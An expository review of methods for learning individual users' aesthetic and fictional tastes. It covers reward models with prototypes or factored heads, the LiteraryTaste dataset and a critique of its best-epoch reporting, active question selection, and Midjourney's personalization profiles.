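Many people enjoy both conventional and strange stories, so assigning them to one group misdescribes them. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) treats each reader as a weighted blend of prototypes, which are typical tastes that the model learns from the data. Each reader's weights add up to one. In one version, the reader's score for a work is the weighted average of the prototypes' scores. In the other, tastes and works are points in the same space, and readers prefer works close to their own point.

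A blend averages the two groups' scores for a single reader, so someone who is half a fan and half a majority reader would value B at 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 and pick it over A 92 percent of the time. A mixture with equal weights predicts 63 percent, because it treats the reader as belonging wholly to one group when we don't know which. The mixture suits a new reader the developer knows little about, and the blend suits a familiar reader with broad taste.

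No blend of these two prototypes can score B above 6 or below −1. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method won't work for users whose tastes fall outside the range of the prototypes. Those are likely to be the readers with the most unusual tastes, and the developer would have to add prototypes for them.

One test used pictures and made-up tastes. The researchers took choices from Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of comparisons by users of image generators, and split 234 active users into two groups. They pretended that one group liked a blue filter and the other a red one, and added filters to the pictures to match. When they added filters to every pair, PAL predicted 95.2 percent of choices correctly and a single reward model predicted 75.4 percent.

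Extra prototypes made almost no difference to accuracy on real choices between summaries of Reddit posts, which was 59.3 percent with one prototype, 59.7 percent with five and 59.5 percent with ten. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the strict instructions and screening that the dataset's developers used, which left little disagreement to learn from. They also report that Pick-a-Pic users agreed on 94 percent of the 12,487 training pairs that several people had judged, and on all of another 2,714 pairs in the validation and test sets. Complete agreement on those 2,714 pairs would be almost impossible if the true rate of disagreement were the same as in the training set, so the figures may partly reflect how the dataset was put together.

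Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, adapt rewards to individual users without sorting them into groups. They embedded both replies in each of about 550,000 pairs and subtracted the rejected reply's embedding from the chosen one's. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these differences vary most, each at right angles to the others. Each direction can serve as a reward head without further training. To fit a user, the method gives more weight to the heads that best predict a few of that user's choices. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) lists several other recent methods that combine shared factors with personal weights.

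The "users" in this test were again criteria from RPR, with five example choices each:

| Criterion | Single head | 100 random directions | 100 directions from the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storytelling | 66% | 78% | 87% |
| Linguistic creativity | 82% | 92% | 95% |
| Humor | 69% | 91% | 98% |

These results are for a reward model with 2 billion parameters. Random directions also produced more than half of the improvement, so that part came from having many heads and five examples. The analysis mattered more with an 8-billion-parameter model, where overall scores were 82 percent for random directions, 84 percent for a single head, and 93 percent for directions from the analysis.

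The weights for storytelling, humor and linguistic creativity were also very similar, with correlations of about 0.87. In this model, the three criteria measure nearly the same thing, a preference for lively writing. They don't distinguish a reader who likes gentle comedy from one who likes bleak satire.

### Reddit communities as groups

Most of these tests used chatbot replies or invented groups. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) used Reddit communities, which people had formed themselves. Its data is votes on comments, not stories, but some of the communities are for jokes, so this is the closest of these cases to creative taste.

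The researchers described comments by 19 attributes. Nine concern style, such as sarcasm and politeness, and ten concern values, such as tradition and achievement. They had a large language model rewrite comments at five levels of each attribute, aiming to keep the meaning the same, and trained small models to tell the levels apart. The preference model then learned how much each attribute matters in a given context. During training, the researchers withheld the attribute information more and more often so that the finished model could work without it.

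Across 45 communities, PrefPalette predicted which of two comments had more net votes 84.9 percent of the time. GPT-4o, which was not trained on the votes, was right 57.9 percent of the time. Most of that 27-point difference was due to training on the votes, since an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on them reached 80.9 percent. A method that also used timing information reached 83.7 percent, so PrefPalette's attributes added only 1.2 points on average. The gain was larger in r/humor, where the nine style attributes raised accuracy from 87.3 to 91.8 percent.

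The learned weights mostly fit the communities' reputations. Length matters most in r/AskHistorians, while directness and sarcasm matter most in r/RoastMe, where people ask strangers to insult them. But the correlation between length and votes in r/AskHistorians was only 0.12, so the attributes explain little about any one vote.

Group scores can also go out of date quickly. PrefPalette learned from votes cast in 2022, and its accuracy fell to 69.3 percent on data from January 2023. A developer who trains a separate head for each community would probably have to keep retraining all of them.

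Each community's score still pools its members' votes, so the score for r/humor would undervalue a dark joke that divided its members the way story B divides readers. Scoring each group separately reduces this problem only to the extent that members of the same group agree.

### How many heads to train

With too few heads, different tastes must share one. Shen and colleagues found that five heads were too few for the nine RPR criteria. Extra heads did little harm because the router gave them low weights, but the router needed more labeled examples to learn which head to use. They suggest merging heads whose predictions are highly correlated. This could accidentally remove a minority taste, since two heads that disagree only about strange stories would make almost identical predictions on a sample of ordinary ones.

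Small groups also have little data. If 2 percent of readers share a taste and the developer has 10,000 comparisons, only about 200 will come from them. That may be enough to adjust a simple head on top of a shared model, but not to train a separate reward model. Chen and colleagues found in simulations that extra prototypes could make predictions worse when each user supplied too few choices. Luo and colleagues sometimes got better results with fewer heads when they had only three examples from a user.

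*Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) looks for a number of groups between a single group for everybody and a separate group for each user. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) deals with sparse data by pooling the choices within each group while still working out who belongs in it. Its method formed more coherent groups than methods that first fit a model to each person and then compare the models. That test used robot movements, so it supports the general approach but not any particular number of groups for fiction.

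Mistakes about small groups do the most harm under a worst-off rule. A few careless raters might end up in a group of their own, and if their head gave everything low scores, training would concentrate on pleasing them.

### When a group label is wrong about the reader

Group scores can be criticized as stereotyping, because they treat each reader as a typical member of a group. Suppose a developer labels 30 of every 100 readers "literary", perhaps based on the books they have bought. Half of these 30 are fans of B, compared with 10 of the other 70. The label is informative, because readers who have it are 3.5 times as likely as the others to be fans.

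If the developer sends B to the literary readers and A to everyone else, the 15 fans in the first group gain 90 points and the other 15 lose 15. The total is 75 points, or 0.75 per reader, the same as if everyone got B. Sorting readers this way spares 60 of them a story they mildly dislike, but it also keeps B from 10 fans who don't fit the stereotype of a literary reader.

Li and colleagues warn that models of a community's taste could reproduce stereotypes, strengthen echo chambers and help people manipulate others. Inferring groups from choices instead of age, nationality or purchases avoids some stereotypes, but a head without a label can learn something harmful that nobody notices. Shen and colleagues recommend testing each head on safety data and switching off any that give higher scores to the replies raters rejected. Developers would have to do this carefully for fiction, because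 a head that gives high scores to violent or bleak stories could fail such a test without being dangerous.

A developer can limit the damage by treating the label as a first guess. It could show all new readers both kinds of story and revise the guess based on what they choose. In the running example, a reader from the "other" group starts with a 1 in 7 chance of being a fan, and choosing stories like B three times in a row raises that chance to about 89 percent.

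## Sixty readers and one hundred pairs: the cost of learning one person's taste

A developer who doesn't want to rely on group labels can learn each reader's taste directly, but this requires enough choices from every reader. The best evidence about what that takes for fiction is *LiteraryTaste*, a dataset that Chung and colleagues published in 2025. They hired 60 people through the freelancing site Upwork and paid each $100. Each person answered a survey that included questions about reading habits and tastes, then read 100 pairs of excerpts and, for each pair, chose the one they liked more or answered "unsure".

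The excerpts were 150 words long and came from old novels, modern fiction, poems, Reddit stories and stories from a workshop for expert writers. Of the 2,000 pairs, 600 compared a human text with one by Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1. Three readers judged each pair.

The average Fleiss' kappa was 0.14, closer to the 0.08 for general readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study than to the 0.41 for experts. If each answer were a simple choice between two texts, that kappa would mean two readers agreed about 57 percent of the time. Some of the disagreement may come from carelessness or indifference rather than taste. Asking readers about the same pair twice would have helped to separate these, but the researchers don't report doing so.

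To describe how the readers differed, the researchers had a language model rate every excerpt on 13 concepts, such as suspense, grief and dialogue that reveals character. They then estimated how much each concept mattered to each reader and sorted the readers into ten clusters. The largest cluster had 21 readers, none with very strong preferences. The smaller clusters were further from the average and had stronger preferences. One consisted of a single reader who loved dialogue. If these profiles are accurate, a pooled score may be least accurate for the readers with the strongest preferences. But 100 choices are few for estimating 13 weights, so some of the extreme profiles may be due to chance.

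### The best of ten tries

Chung and colleagues report that personal models predicted readers' choices with 75.8 percent accuracy, while a model of the majority's choices reached 67.7 percent. To build the personal models, they fine-tuned a copy of ModernBERT-large, a language model suited to classifying text, for each reader. They trained each copy on 90 of the reader's choices, tested it on the other 10, and repeated this ten times so that every choice was in the test set once.

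The 75.8 percent is too high because the researchers also used the test choices to pick the model. They trained for ten passes through the data, or epochs, measured accuracy on the test choices after each one, and reported the best of the ten results.

With only ten test choices, luck matters a lot. If ten people each guessed all ten choices by flipping a coin, the luckiest would get 7.4 right on average, so this procedure could yield 74 percent for models that had learned nothing. Successive epochs of one model make many of the same mistakes, so the real inflation is smaller, but its size is unknown. Averaging over 600 training runs makes the 75.8 percent look precise but doesn't remove the bias.

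The majority model had about 200 test pairs each time, and the best of ten random guessers would average only 55 percent on a test that size. Picking the best epoch therefore raises the personal models' scores much more than the majority model's. For this reason, the 8-point gap between the two headline figures is not good evidence that personal taste is easier to predict than collective taste.

The other personal models support this suspicion:

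| Personal model | Best epoch picked on test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, fully fine-tuned | Yes | 75.8% |
| Neural network on text embeddings | Yes | 71.2% |
| Logistic regression on text embeddings | No | 62.4% |
| o4-mini with a written profile of the reader | No | 61.4% |
| o4-mini with five of the reader's choices | No | 56.5% |
| Decision tree on text embeddings | No | 54.5% |

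The two models that did best are also the two for which the researchers picked the best result to report. A model that is really right 62 percent of the time would average about 75 percent if the researchers reported the best of three independent tries. The fine-tuned model may still be better than logistic regression, since it can learn more complicated patterns, but this test can't establish by how much.

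The claim that 15 choices are enough for about 70 percent accuracy has the same problem, because 70 percent is less than the lucky coin-flippers would get. The improvement with more training choices is better evidence that the models learned something, because the researchers picked the best epoch at every training size. They could easily have avoided the bias by setting aside 10 of the 90 training choices to pick the epoch.

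### Personal models and general taste

An accuracy of about 62 percent from 90 choices is clearly better than guessing. The result would matter most if a general model predicted the same readers' choices less accurately, but Chung and colleagues did not test how well the majority model predicts individuals.

The kappa can be used to estimate roughly how often a general model would match individual choices. If two readers agree 57 percent of the time, all three agree on about 36 percent of pairs and split two to one on the rest. A model that matches 67.7 percent of the majority labels would then match about 60 percent of individual choices if its mistakes are spread evenly across all pairs, and about 68 percent if they fall only on pairs that divided the readers. The 62 percent for personal logistic regression is within this range. The general model may not need training, because o4-mini predicted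 the majority labels about as well without any examples.

Some of what the personal models learned was probably shared taste. Only six of the 60 readers preferred the human texts to the AI ones overall, so a model could have gained accuracy for most readers just by recognizing AI prose.

Another of the researchers' models predicted new readers' choices without being trained on any of them. It started from logistic regression weights shared by all readers and adjusted them slightly according to each new reader's survey answers. Its accuracy was 63.4 percent, at least as high as that of logistic regression trained on 90 of the reader's own choices. The researchers used test results to decide when to stop training this model too, but luck had much less influence because there were several hundred test choices.

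Personal taste in fiction may still exist and be learnable. A personal model that started from general taste and adjusted it would probably do better than one that learns everything from 90 choices. But the data does not yet show that collecting a reader's choices improves predictions for that reader. In the earlier routing example, guessing was worthwhile only if it was right more than two thirds of the time. An accuracy of 62 percent would fall short, although predicting choices between excerpts is not quite the same task.

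### Asking readers what they like

A survey takes much less time than judging 100 pairs, so it would be convenient if people could describe their taste in one. Chung and colleagues asked readers why they read, which genres they enjoy, and how much they value 12 qualities, such as original style or surprising plots. The answers varied widely, especially about genre.

The survey answers were only slightly useful for predicting choices. o4-mini was right 61.4 percent of the time when given the answers and the reader's demographic details. It was equally accurate with a profile written from 90 of the reader's choices, but predictions based on general taste alone could be this accurate. Adding five example choices to the survey answers reduced accuracy to 59.2 percent. Fine-tuning one ModernBERT model on everyone's survey answers and choices gave an accuracy of only 54.4 percent.

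This may reflect the questions more than readers' self-knowledge. Readers in four of the clusters widely agreed that they read to expand their world view, which doesn't help predict whether someone will like a particular paragraph. More specific answers were sometimes informative. All nine readers in one cluster said they enjoyed crime, mystery or thrillers, and their choices favored suspense. A reader who writes "no sentimental endings" tells the developer more than one who rates "arouses feelings" as somewhat important.

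### What fifteen choices cost

The $100 and two to five hours per reader include the survey, so each pair cost roughly $1 and took 1 to 3 minutes. Most of that time went into reading the 300 words, and the researchers removed two people who had spent less than 10 seconds on each pair. If time and pay rise in proportion to the number of words, the costs are:

| What readers compare | Words to read | Payment | Time |
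|---|---|---|---|
| 15 pairs of excerpts | 4,500 | $15 | 18–45 minutes |
| 100 pairs of excerpts | 30,000 | $100 | 2–5 hours |
| One pair of 90,000-word novels | 180,000 | $600 | 12–30 hours |
| 15 pairs of novels | 2.7 million | $9,000 | 180–450 hours |
| 15 pairs of excerpts for each of a million users | 4.5 billion | $15 million | 300,000–750,000 hours |

A company would not normally pay its users to state their preferences, so for a million users, their time matters more than the money. Fifteen pairs require as much reading as nine 500-word stories, and most of the excerpts will not be what the user came for. Someone who wants one bedtime story won't accept that, though someone who plans to read every week might.

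Excerpts are quick to judge partly because they leave out much of what people care about in a novel. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that 150 words can't reveal preferences about narrative arcs. A reader might choose the better paragraph every time and still hate how the book ends. Summaries could test preferences about plot in a few hundred words.

Comparing pictures takes far less time. In *Learning Personalized Photographic Style from Pairwise User Preferences* (2026), participants compared pairs of photographs in a session estimated to take 10 to 20 minutes, including instructions.

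### Choosing questions that reveal more

A developer can also ask fewer questions by choosing more informative ones. Each choice between two texts provides at most one bit of information, so even perfectly consistent answers can't always distinguish ten equally common types of reader in fewer than four questions. If readers pick the text they prefer only 88 percent of the time, the minimum is about seven questions on average. A developer who picks questions at random needs many more, because a lot of the answers repeat what the developer already knows.

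Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, introduced a method called PReF that chooses its questions. It first learns a small set of base reward functions φ from many people's choices, then describes each user u by a set of weights w:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_j w_{u,j}\,\phi_j(x,y)$$

A new user's choices are needed only to estimate the weights, which is an ordinary logistic regression. This resembles the directions that Luo and colleagues found with principal component analysis. The new part is how PReF picks the next question. For a pair of outputs whose base scores differ by d, its uncertainty about the user's preference is proportional to:

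$$\sqrt{d^{\top} H^{-1} d}, \qquad H = \rho I + \sum_s p_s(1-p_s)\,d_s d_s^{\top}$$

The sum is over the questions already asked, p<sub>s</sub> is the predicted chance that the user picks the first output in question s, and ρ is a small constant. The method asks about the pair with the highest uncertainty.

Suppose there are two base functions, strangeness and pace, and ρ is 1. A reader has compared four pairs of stories, the stories in each pair differed by 2 points only in strangeness, and the model still gives each story a 50% chance of being chosen. Another such pair would have an uncertainty of 2/√5, or 0.89, while a pair that differs by 2 points only in pace would have an uncertainty of 2. The next question should therefore compare a fast story with a slow one.

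With this method, 15 questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones. At the speed of the readers in *LiteraryTaste*, 15 questions would take 18 to 45 minutes, compared with 48 minutes to two hours for 40.

*Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) applies a similar idea without base functions. The system estimates how likely the newcomer is to share each earlier user's taste, and it asks the question that should reduce its uncertainty fastest. It then predicts the newcomer's choices from the labels that the most similar earlier users gave to similar pairs. For a reader with a rare taste, this works only if an earlier user shared it.

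### From simulated users to real ones

Instead of estimating weights, variational preference learning (VPL) uses a network to summarize a user's choices as a list of numbers, which the reward model takes as an extra input. The method comes from *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024). Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with VPL and with PAL, the prototype method described earlier, on 84 users simulated by language models. Each user had two preferences, such as one for short answers.

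| Method | After 5 choices | After 10 choices | After 20 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

The table's caption calls these figures win rates over unpersonalized replies and the text calls them AUC, but PReF and VPL did well by either measure. Five to ten choices seem to be enough to learn a taste made up of two simple rules that the user always follows.

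Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers. Each made 15 choices to teach the system, then 15 more between a GPT-4o reply and a version of it personalized for them. The volunteers chose the personalized version 67 percent of the time, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 57 to 77 percent. This is encouraging for so little data, but the researchers didn't compare replies personalized for the volunteer with replies personalized for someone else, so the volunteers may have liked a change that most people would like.

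Results on real people's chatbot choices are much less impressive. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, assembled a benchmark from 854 users of Chatbot Arena and PRISM, keeping mainly pairs that language models disagreed about. All the models in this comparison are versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

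| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge, no information about the user | 53.7% | 52.8% |
| VPL | 54.9% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 56.7% | 54.2% |
| SynthesizeMe, with profile and example choices | 61.6% | 55.2% |
| Ordinary reward model, not personalized | 68.3% | 64.3% |

The ordinary reward model did best even though it had no information about individual users. It had the advantage of learning from thousands of choices that the personalized methods could not use. But a developer with many users would have that data too, so the result still suggests that a good general model can be more useful than a handful of personal choices. When the researchers added personal profiles to reward models of this kind, any improvements were too small to distinguish from chance.

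SynthesizeMe, the researchers' own method, turns choices into a written profile. A language model generates possible reasons for each of a user's choices and keeps those that help predict the user's other choices. It then writes a description of the user and selects a few revealing examples. With a larger Llama model, accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose from 56.7 to 62.0 percent, and each additional choice from 2 to 15 added about 0.8 points. The examples alone also reached 62.0 percent, while the description alone reached 53.7 percent, so the description seems to have contributed little.

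The same method produced the 61.4 percent for written profiles in *LiteraryTaste*, where accuracy hardly changed between 15 choices and 90. A short description may not have room for what the later choices reveal, but users can read and correct it.

### How few choices are enough?

Some results from 2026 suggest that very few choices can be enough. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports accuracy on Chatbot Arena users of 59.8 percent with one choice per user, 64.6 percent with two, 72.7 percent with three and 72.5 percent with four. Three choices may therefore be enough for this model to learn most of what it can from a user. But 72.7 percent is not far above the 68 to 71 percent that Ryan and colleagues got from ordinary reward models on Chatbot Arena, so much of that accuracy may reflect general taste rather than the user's own.

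The clearest test uses only cases where people disagree. Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 generated pictures, with about 15 raters per picture. Their model learns a numerical description of each person in the training data. For a new user, it takes 15 ratings, finds the five training users whose liked pictures are most similar to the new user's, and blends their descriptions.

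This model correctly predicted which of two pictures a new user would rate higher 66.3 percent of the time, compared with 64.3 percent for the pooled score HPSv3. The 2-point lead may not come from personalization, because the model had trained on ratings from the same collection and HPSv3 had not. On pairs where users disagreed, a score that is the same for everyone should be right no more than 50 percent of the time. The personalized model was right 55.2 percent of the time for new users and 61.4 percent for users in its training data, who had typically rated hundreds of pictures.

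So 15 ratings gave only about 5 points over chance on the pairs where personal taste matters. Many of the pairs had nearly tied ratings, which made the task harder. When the researchers left out pairs with similar ratings, accuracy on the full test rose to nearly 80 percent. A developer could similarly save users' time by asking about works that differ a lot.

Maerten and colleagues also used the model to rewrite prompts for six people from the training data, then had participants compare the resulting pictures. Pictures tailored to the participant had an Elo rating of 1065, compared with 1038 for pictures tailored to someone else and 1016 for unmodified pictures. At those ratings, people would choose their own version over another person's only about 54 percent of the time. More than 40 percent of the gain over the unmodified pictures came from changes that suited other people too.

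### Saying why

A choice shows which work someone prefers but not why. A reader might pick a story for its narrator despite disliking its subject, and a model could wrongly learn that they like the subject. In *ViPer* (Salehi, Shafiei and colleagues, 2024), users instead commented on 8 to 20 pictures, explaining what they liked or disliked. A vision-language model turned the comments into lists of attributes, such as "gloomy" or "vibrant colors", which steered the image generator towards what the user liked and away from what they disliked.

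The researchers tested this on 20 people. Each person ranked eight pictures made from the same prompt, one of which was personalized for them. When the other seven were unpersonalized, people ranked their own first 86.1 percent of the time. When the other seven were personalized for other users, they ranked their own first 65.4 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent by chance. The second result is better evidence of personal taste because a general improvement would have helped all eight pictures.

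Choosing one's own picture from eight 65.4 percent of the time would correspond to choosing it about 93 percent of the time in pairs, if the other seven were equally appealing. That is far more than the 54 percent for Maerten and colleagues. Comments probably explain some of the difference, but the tests were not equally hard. Salehi and colleagues say they tried to avoid users with similar preferences, and strong changes of style are easier to notice than the changes in lighting and camera angle that Maerten and colleagues' method often made.

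Comments should suit fiction well, because a reader who has just spent two minutes on a pair of excerpts could add a sentence of explanation in a few seconds. However, Salehi and colleagues acknowledge that some people find it hard to explain their taste, which would still have to be learned from their choices.

### Using what people already do

The easiest information to collect is what users leave behind without being asked. For *ImageGem*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025) collected the public activity of 57,000 users of Civitai, a website where people share pictures and customized image generators. The dataset contains nearly 5 million pictures and 242,000 LoRAs, which are small add-ons that change a generator's style.

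This history helps predict what people will make next. From about a million pictures, the best method put a user's next picture among its top 100 suggestions 24 percent of the time. But people often make several similar pictures in a row, so the method may be recognizing a current project rather than a lasting taste. People also don't necessarily like every picture they make. Civitai's likes and other emoji reactions are anonymous, so they can't be used to tell what a particular user liked.

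The researchers also used people's pictures to adjust LoRAs towards their taste. To judge the results, they had models measure how similar the new pictures were to the user's earlier ones, and didn't ask the users. *Premier* (2026), which personalizes a generator from eight pictures that a user liked, used human judges, but they were experts who judged on the user's behalf after seeing six of the user's favorites. In both cases, we don't know whether the users themselves would have been happier.

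Passive data also favors common tastes. Guo and colleagues found too few LoRAs for less popular subjects, such as scenery, to personalize well for those subjects. If a service doesn't have a reader's favorite kind of story, the reader can't leave any record there of liking it.

Large services still have good reasons to use such data. *Textual User Taste* (2026) describes an audio service that writes a profile of each user from what they play, repeat, follow and hide. Users can add notes, such as "more jazz", which the system keeps separate from what it inferred. A fiction service could build similar profiles from the stories that users finish, abandon or reread. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) reports that a method using only a person's existing texts, with no labeled choices, matched VPL, although the paper measured success by word overlap with a reference text.

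People's choices while using a system are easier to interpret than clicks, but they accumulate slowly. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) adapts a model to individual researchers' taste in research proposals. In one test, seven researchers each compared 25 pairs of proposals in one sitting, 15 to adapt the model and 10 to check its predictions. In real use, a single sitting produced the equivalent of at most six comparisons, and even the most active user supplied no more than 12 in total.

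## Midjourney and writing assistants: profiles and controls for each user

The image generator Midjourney learns a profile from each user's ratings. Users make hundreds of choices to get pictures they like better, though few people would do that for a research system. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, which write text, rely more on samples, menus and written instructions.

### From 200 ratings to 40

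Midjourney introduced personalization in June 2024. Users built a profile by comparing pairs of pictures on its website or "liking" pictures while browsing. The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images* reports that they needed at least 200 ratings or likes before they could apply the profile by adding "--p" to a prompt.

At the end of that year the company cut the minimum to 40 ratings. According to Midjourney's *Profiles and Moodboards*, a profile "should be fairly stable by 200" ratings and still improves with 2,000. The announcement includes no test of these figures and doesn't define "stable". The Decoder's *Midjourney adds faster model customization and mood board support* quotes the founder, David Holz, saying that users "shouldn't practically need 10,000 anymore", so some had presumably been making that many.

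If a user needs three seconds to choose between two pictures, even 200 ratings take little time. The same number of choices between short excerpts of fiction would take hours at the speed of the readers in *LiteraryTaste*:

| Ratings | Result, according to Midjourney | Time for pairs of pictures | Time for pairs of excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Enough to start | 2 minutes | 40 minutes to 2 hours |
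| 200 | Fairly stable profile | 10 minutes | 3 to 10 hours |
| 2,000 | Further improvement | 1 hour 40 minutes | 33 to 100 hours |

Version 7 (V7) came out in April 2025. Slashdot's *Midjourney Releases V7, Its First New AI Image Model* quotes TechCrunch's report that it was the first version with personalization on by default, and that users had to rate about 200 pictures before using it. Midjourney's *Version* says that V8.1, released in April 2026, also requires users to unlock a profile first. Mostly enthusiasts would rate pictures if it were optional, but the requirement makes everyone do it, including people who click carelessly to get past it and end up with a poor profile.

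The current main model, V8.2, became the default on July 24, 2026, according to Crosley's *Midjourney V8 Prompting* (2026). The October entries in Releasebot's *Midjourney Release Notes* mention nothing newer. A sister model for anime followed in November (niji・journey, *Welcome to Niji 8!*, 2026). Midjourney's *Version 8.2* claims that personalization now captures users' taste "much better", especially for people with many ratings, but gives no figures.

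Midjourney also changed how people rate pictures in 2026, when it introduced an interface where users scroll through a list and click the ones they like. Midjourney's *Personalization and Web Updates* calls this faster and more accurate than comparing pairs, again without figures. A list has a clear advantage when someone dislikes both pictures in a pair, because they can pass over both. But a picture the user didn't click is harder to interpret, since they may have disliked it or barely looked at it.

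### What a profile changes

A prompt such as "a cat in a field of poppies" leaves the light, colors, medium and composition open. Midjourney says its generator used to fill these gaps according to the combined preferences and biases of its community, which are close to those of the consensus reader. A profile fills them according to the user's own preferences, so it should matter more when the prompt specifies less about how the picture should look.

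When someone uses a profile, Midjourney adds a short code to the prompt. Midjourney's *Personalization* explains that other people can copy the code to make pictures with that person's taste. A setting called "stylize" controls how strongly the profile affects the picture, from 0 to 1,000, with a default of 100. The Decoder's *Midjourney V8 rolls out with 5x faster generation* reports that the company recommended the maximum for the first test version of V8. Users who keep the default may therefore get only a mild version of their own taste.

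Midjourney has not explained how the code works. The blogger thesephist guesses that it stands for a LoRA or a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal state to push its output in some direction. With steering vectors, two blended profiles would work like this:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2)$$

Here h is the generator's internal state, v<sub>1</sub> and v<sub>2</sub> are the directions for the two profiles, w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub> are their shares of the blend, and α is the strength. This would explain why users can share, blend and adjust profiles so easily, but it is a guess. If it is right, the profile changes how the generator makes each picture rather than just selecting from finished ones.

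Blending profiles could also cancel out a preference. If one profile shifts images towards bright colors and the other shifts them equally far towards dull ones, an even blend leaves the colors at their default.

The same thing can happen within one profile, because a person's taste depends on what they are making. Suppose an illustrator values bright pictures 2 points above dark ones when working on a children's book, and 2 points below them when working on a horror poster. If half the ratings come from each project, bright pictures win half the time and the profile shows no preference about brightness, even though the illustrator had a strong preference in both projects.

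Separate profiles for separate projects solve this, and Midjourney has offered them since the end of 2024. niji・journey's *Introducing personalization on mobile!* (2025) describes a global profile, which draws on the user's rankings and very slightly on their likes, and named profiles, which draw only on rankings.

### Gwern Branwen's 5,445 ratings

Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes about AI, gives the most detailed account of rating images for a Midjourney profile. Before V7 came out, he made 5,445 ratings in about a week. He could "definitely see the difference", and found the profile useful for avoiding the usual Midjourney look of many colors and a single centered figure, often a sexualized woman. But he felt he gained very little after the first 400 or so ratings.

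This is one person's impression, and he knew when his profile was on. It agrees fairly well with the company's statement that profiles are stable by 200 ratings. It is harder to reconcile with the claim that people with very many ratings benefit most from V8.2, unless the newer model makes better use of those ratings.

Gwern blamed the image pairs more than the idea, because many pictures were malformed, repeated or nearly alike, and some pairs differed in every possible way. If a user prefers a De Stijl painting to a photograph of a swimsuit model, the reason could be the medium, the subject, the colors or a flaw in the photograph. He wanted pairs that were as similar as possible except in their aesthetics.

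He also thought that a good model could predict more than 95 percent of his answers in advance. The information in an answer that the model expects with probability p is, on average:

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A choice that the model can predict with only 50 percent confidence provides 1 bit of information, while one that it can predict with 95 percent confidence provides 0.29 bits, so about 3.5 predictable choices provide as much information as one uncertain choice. Gwern guessed that 50 well-chosen pairs could do better than the 1,500 or more he had rated, a thirtyfold reduction. Shenfeld and colleagues' method for choosing questions achieved about a threefold reduction, so Gwern's guess may be too optimistic.

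The formula also counts every unpredictable answer as informative, but a user who doesn't care which of two pictures wins will answer unpredictably without revealing a preference. Nearly identical pictures would produce many such answers. The most useful pairs probably differ clearly, but in only one or two ways.

Midjourney's *V8.1 Updates* says that the ratings were also helping to improve V8.2, the model that everyone shares. A pair can help improve that model even if the company could already predict which one the user would choose. Gwern suspected that the interface put the company's own ranking tasks ahead of his profile. If Midjourney weights all ratings equally in the shared model, his 5,445 ratings count as much as those of 136 people who each stopped at 40.

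After many ratings, one user had to force himself not to pick the glossy, unoriginal picture just because it was the easy choice. If other users tire in the same way, extra ratings could make a profile less personal, because the later choices would follow consensus taste more than the user's own.

Replies to his comment were mixed. One user had ranked about 2,000 pictures and disliked most of them, but found that the resulting profile captured some of their key tastes, including a feeling for narrative detail. Another regretted spending 90 minutes on it.

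Gwern later became more favorable. In *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, he estimates how much information each step adds to a finished illustration. He credits his profile, by then based on more than 9,000 ratings, with up to 13 bits, the prompt text with up to 20, and repeatedly picking the best of four pictures with up to 20 more.

The 13 bits are the base-2 logarithm of the number of ratings. By that formula, the first 400 ratings supply 8.6 bits and the next 8,600 only about 4.5, which fits his earlier impression. But the number of ratings doesn't determine how much information they contain. 9,000 answers could carry up to 9,000 bits, or almost none if the model could predict them all. His better argument is that a user rates images once and benefits in every later picture. He calls the feature "inefficient, noisy, and crude" in *Midjourney Personalization Flaws*, but still recommends it.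 He advised rating until the profile takes effect and then stopping.

Midjourney's announcements don't report a blind test in which people compare pictures made with their own profile and with a stranger's. Without one, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from learning the user's taste and how much from moving away from a default that many people are tired of. In Maerten and colleagues' test, people's own versions did only slightly better than other people's.

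### Showing a style instead of rating pictures

Users can skip the ratings by supplying examples. Midjourney's *Moodboards* explains how to build a style from uploaded, linked or previously generated pictures. A moodboard can cover a wider range of looks than a style reference, which usually copies the look of one or a few pictures. Cooper says in *Midjourney V8 is live on alpha* that a style reference takes the colors, texture, lighting and medium from a picture and leaves out its content, much as Krea's references do.

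Examples that fix the style more precisely may produce less varied results. In *Sref Codes, Image Style References, Moodboards in Midjourney*, ciguleva used four pictures of cats as references, and the new cats looked almost the same. A style code, which refers to a saved style, had produced cats with more varied shapes and details. This was a single informal trial, but the result is plausible because Midjourney blends the reference pictures into one look.

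In the Style Creator, the user enters a prompt, picks the most appealing pictures from a grid, and repeats this until the system has built a style code. Cooper writes that most styles settle after 5 to 10 rounds and hardly change after 15. That is far fewer steps than 200 ratings, but the code describes only one look, while a profile has to cover everything the user might ask for.

These tools suit people who recognize what they like but can't name it. In September 2026, Midjourney began testing previews that show a user's current prompt in liked and featured styles, so users can click on a style instead of describing it. Midjourney decides which styles to feature.

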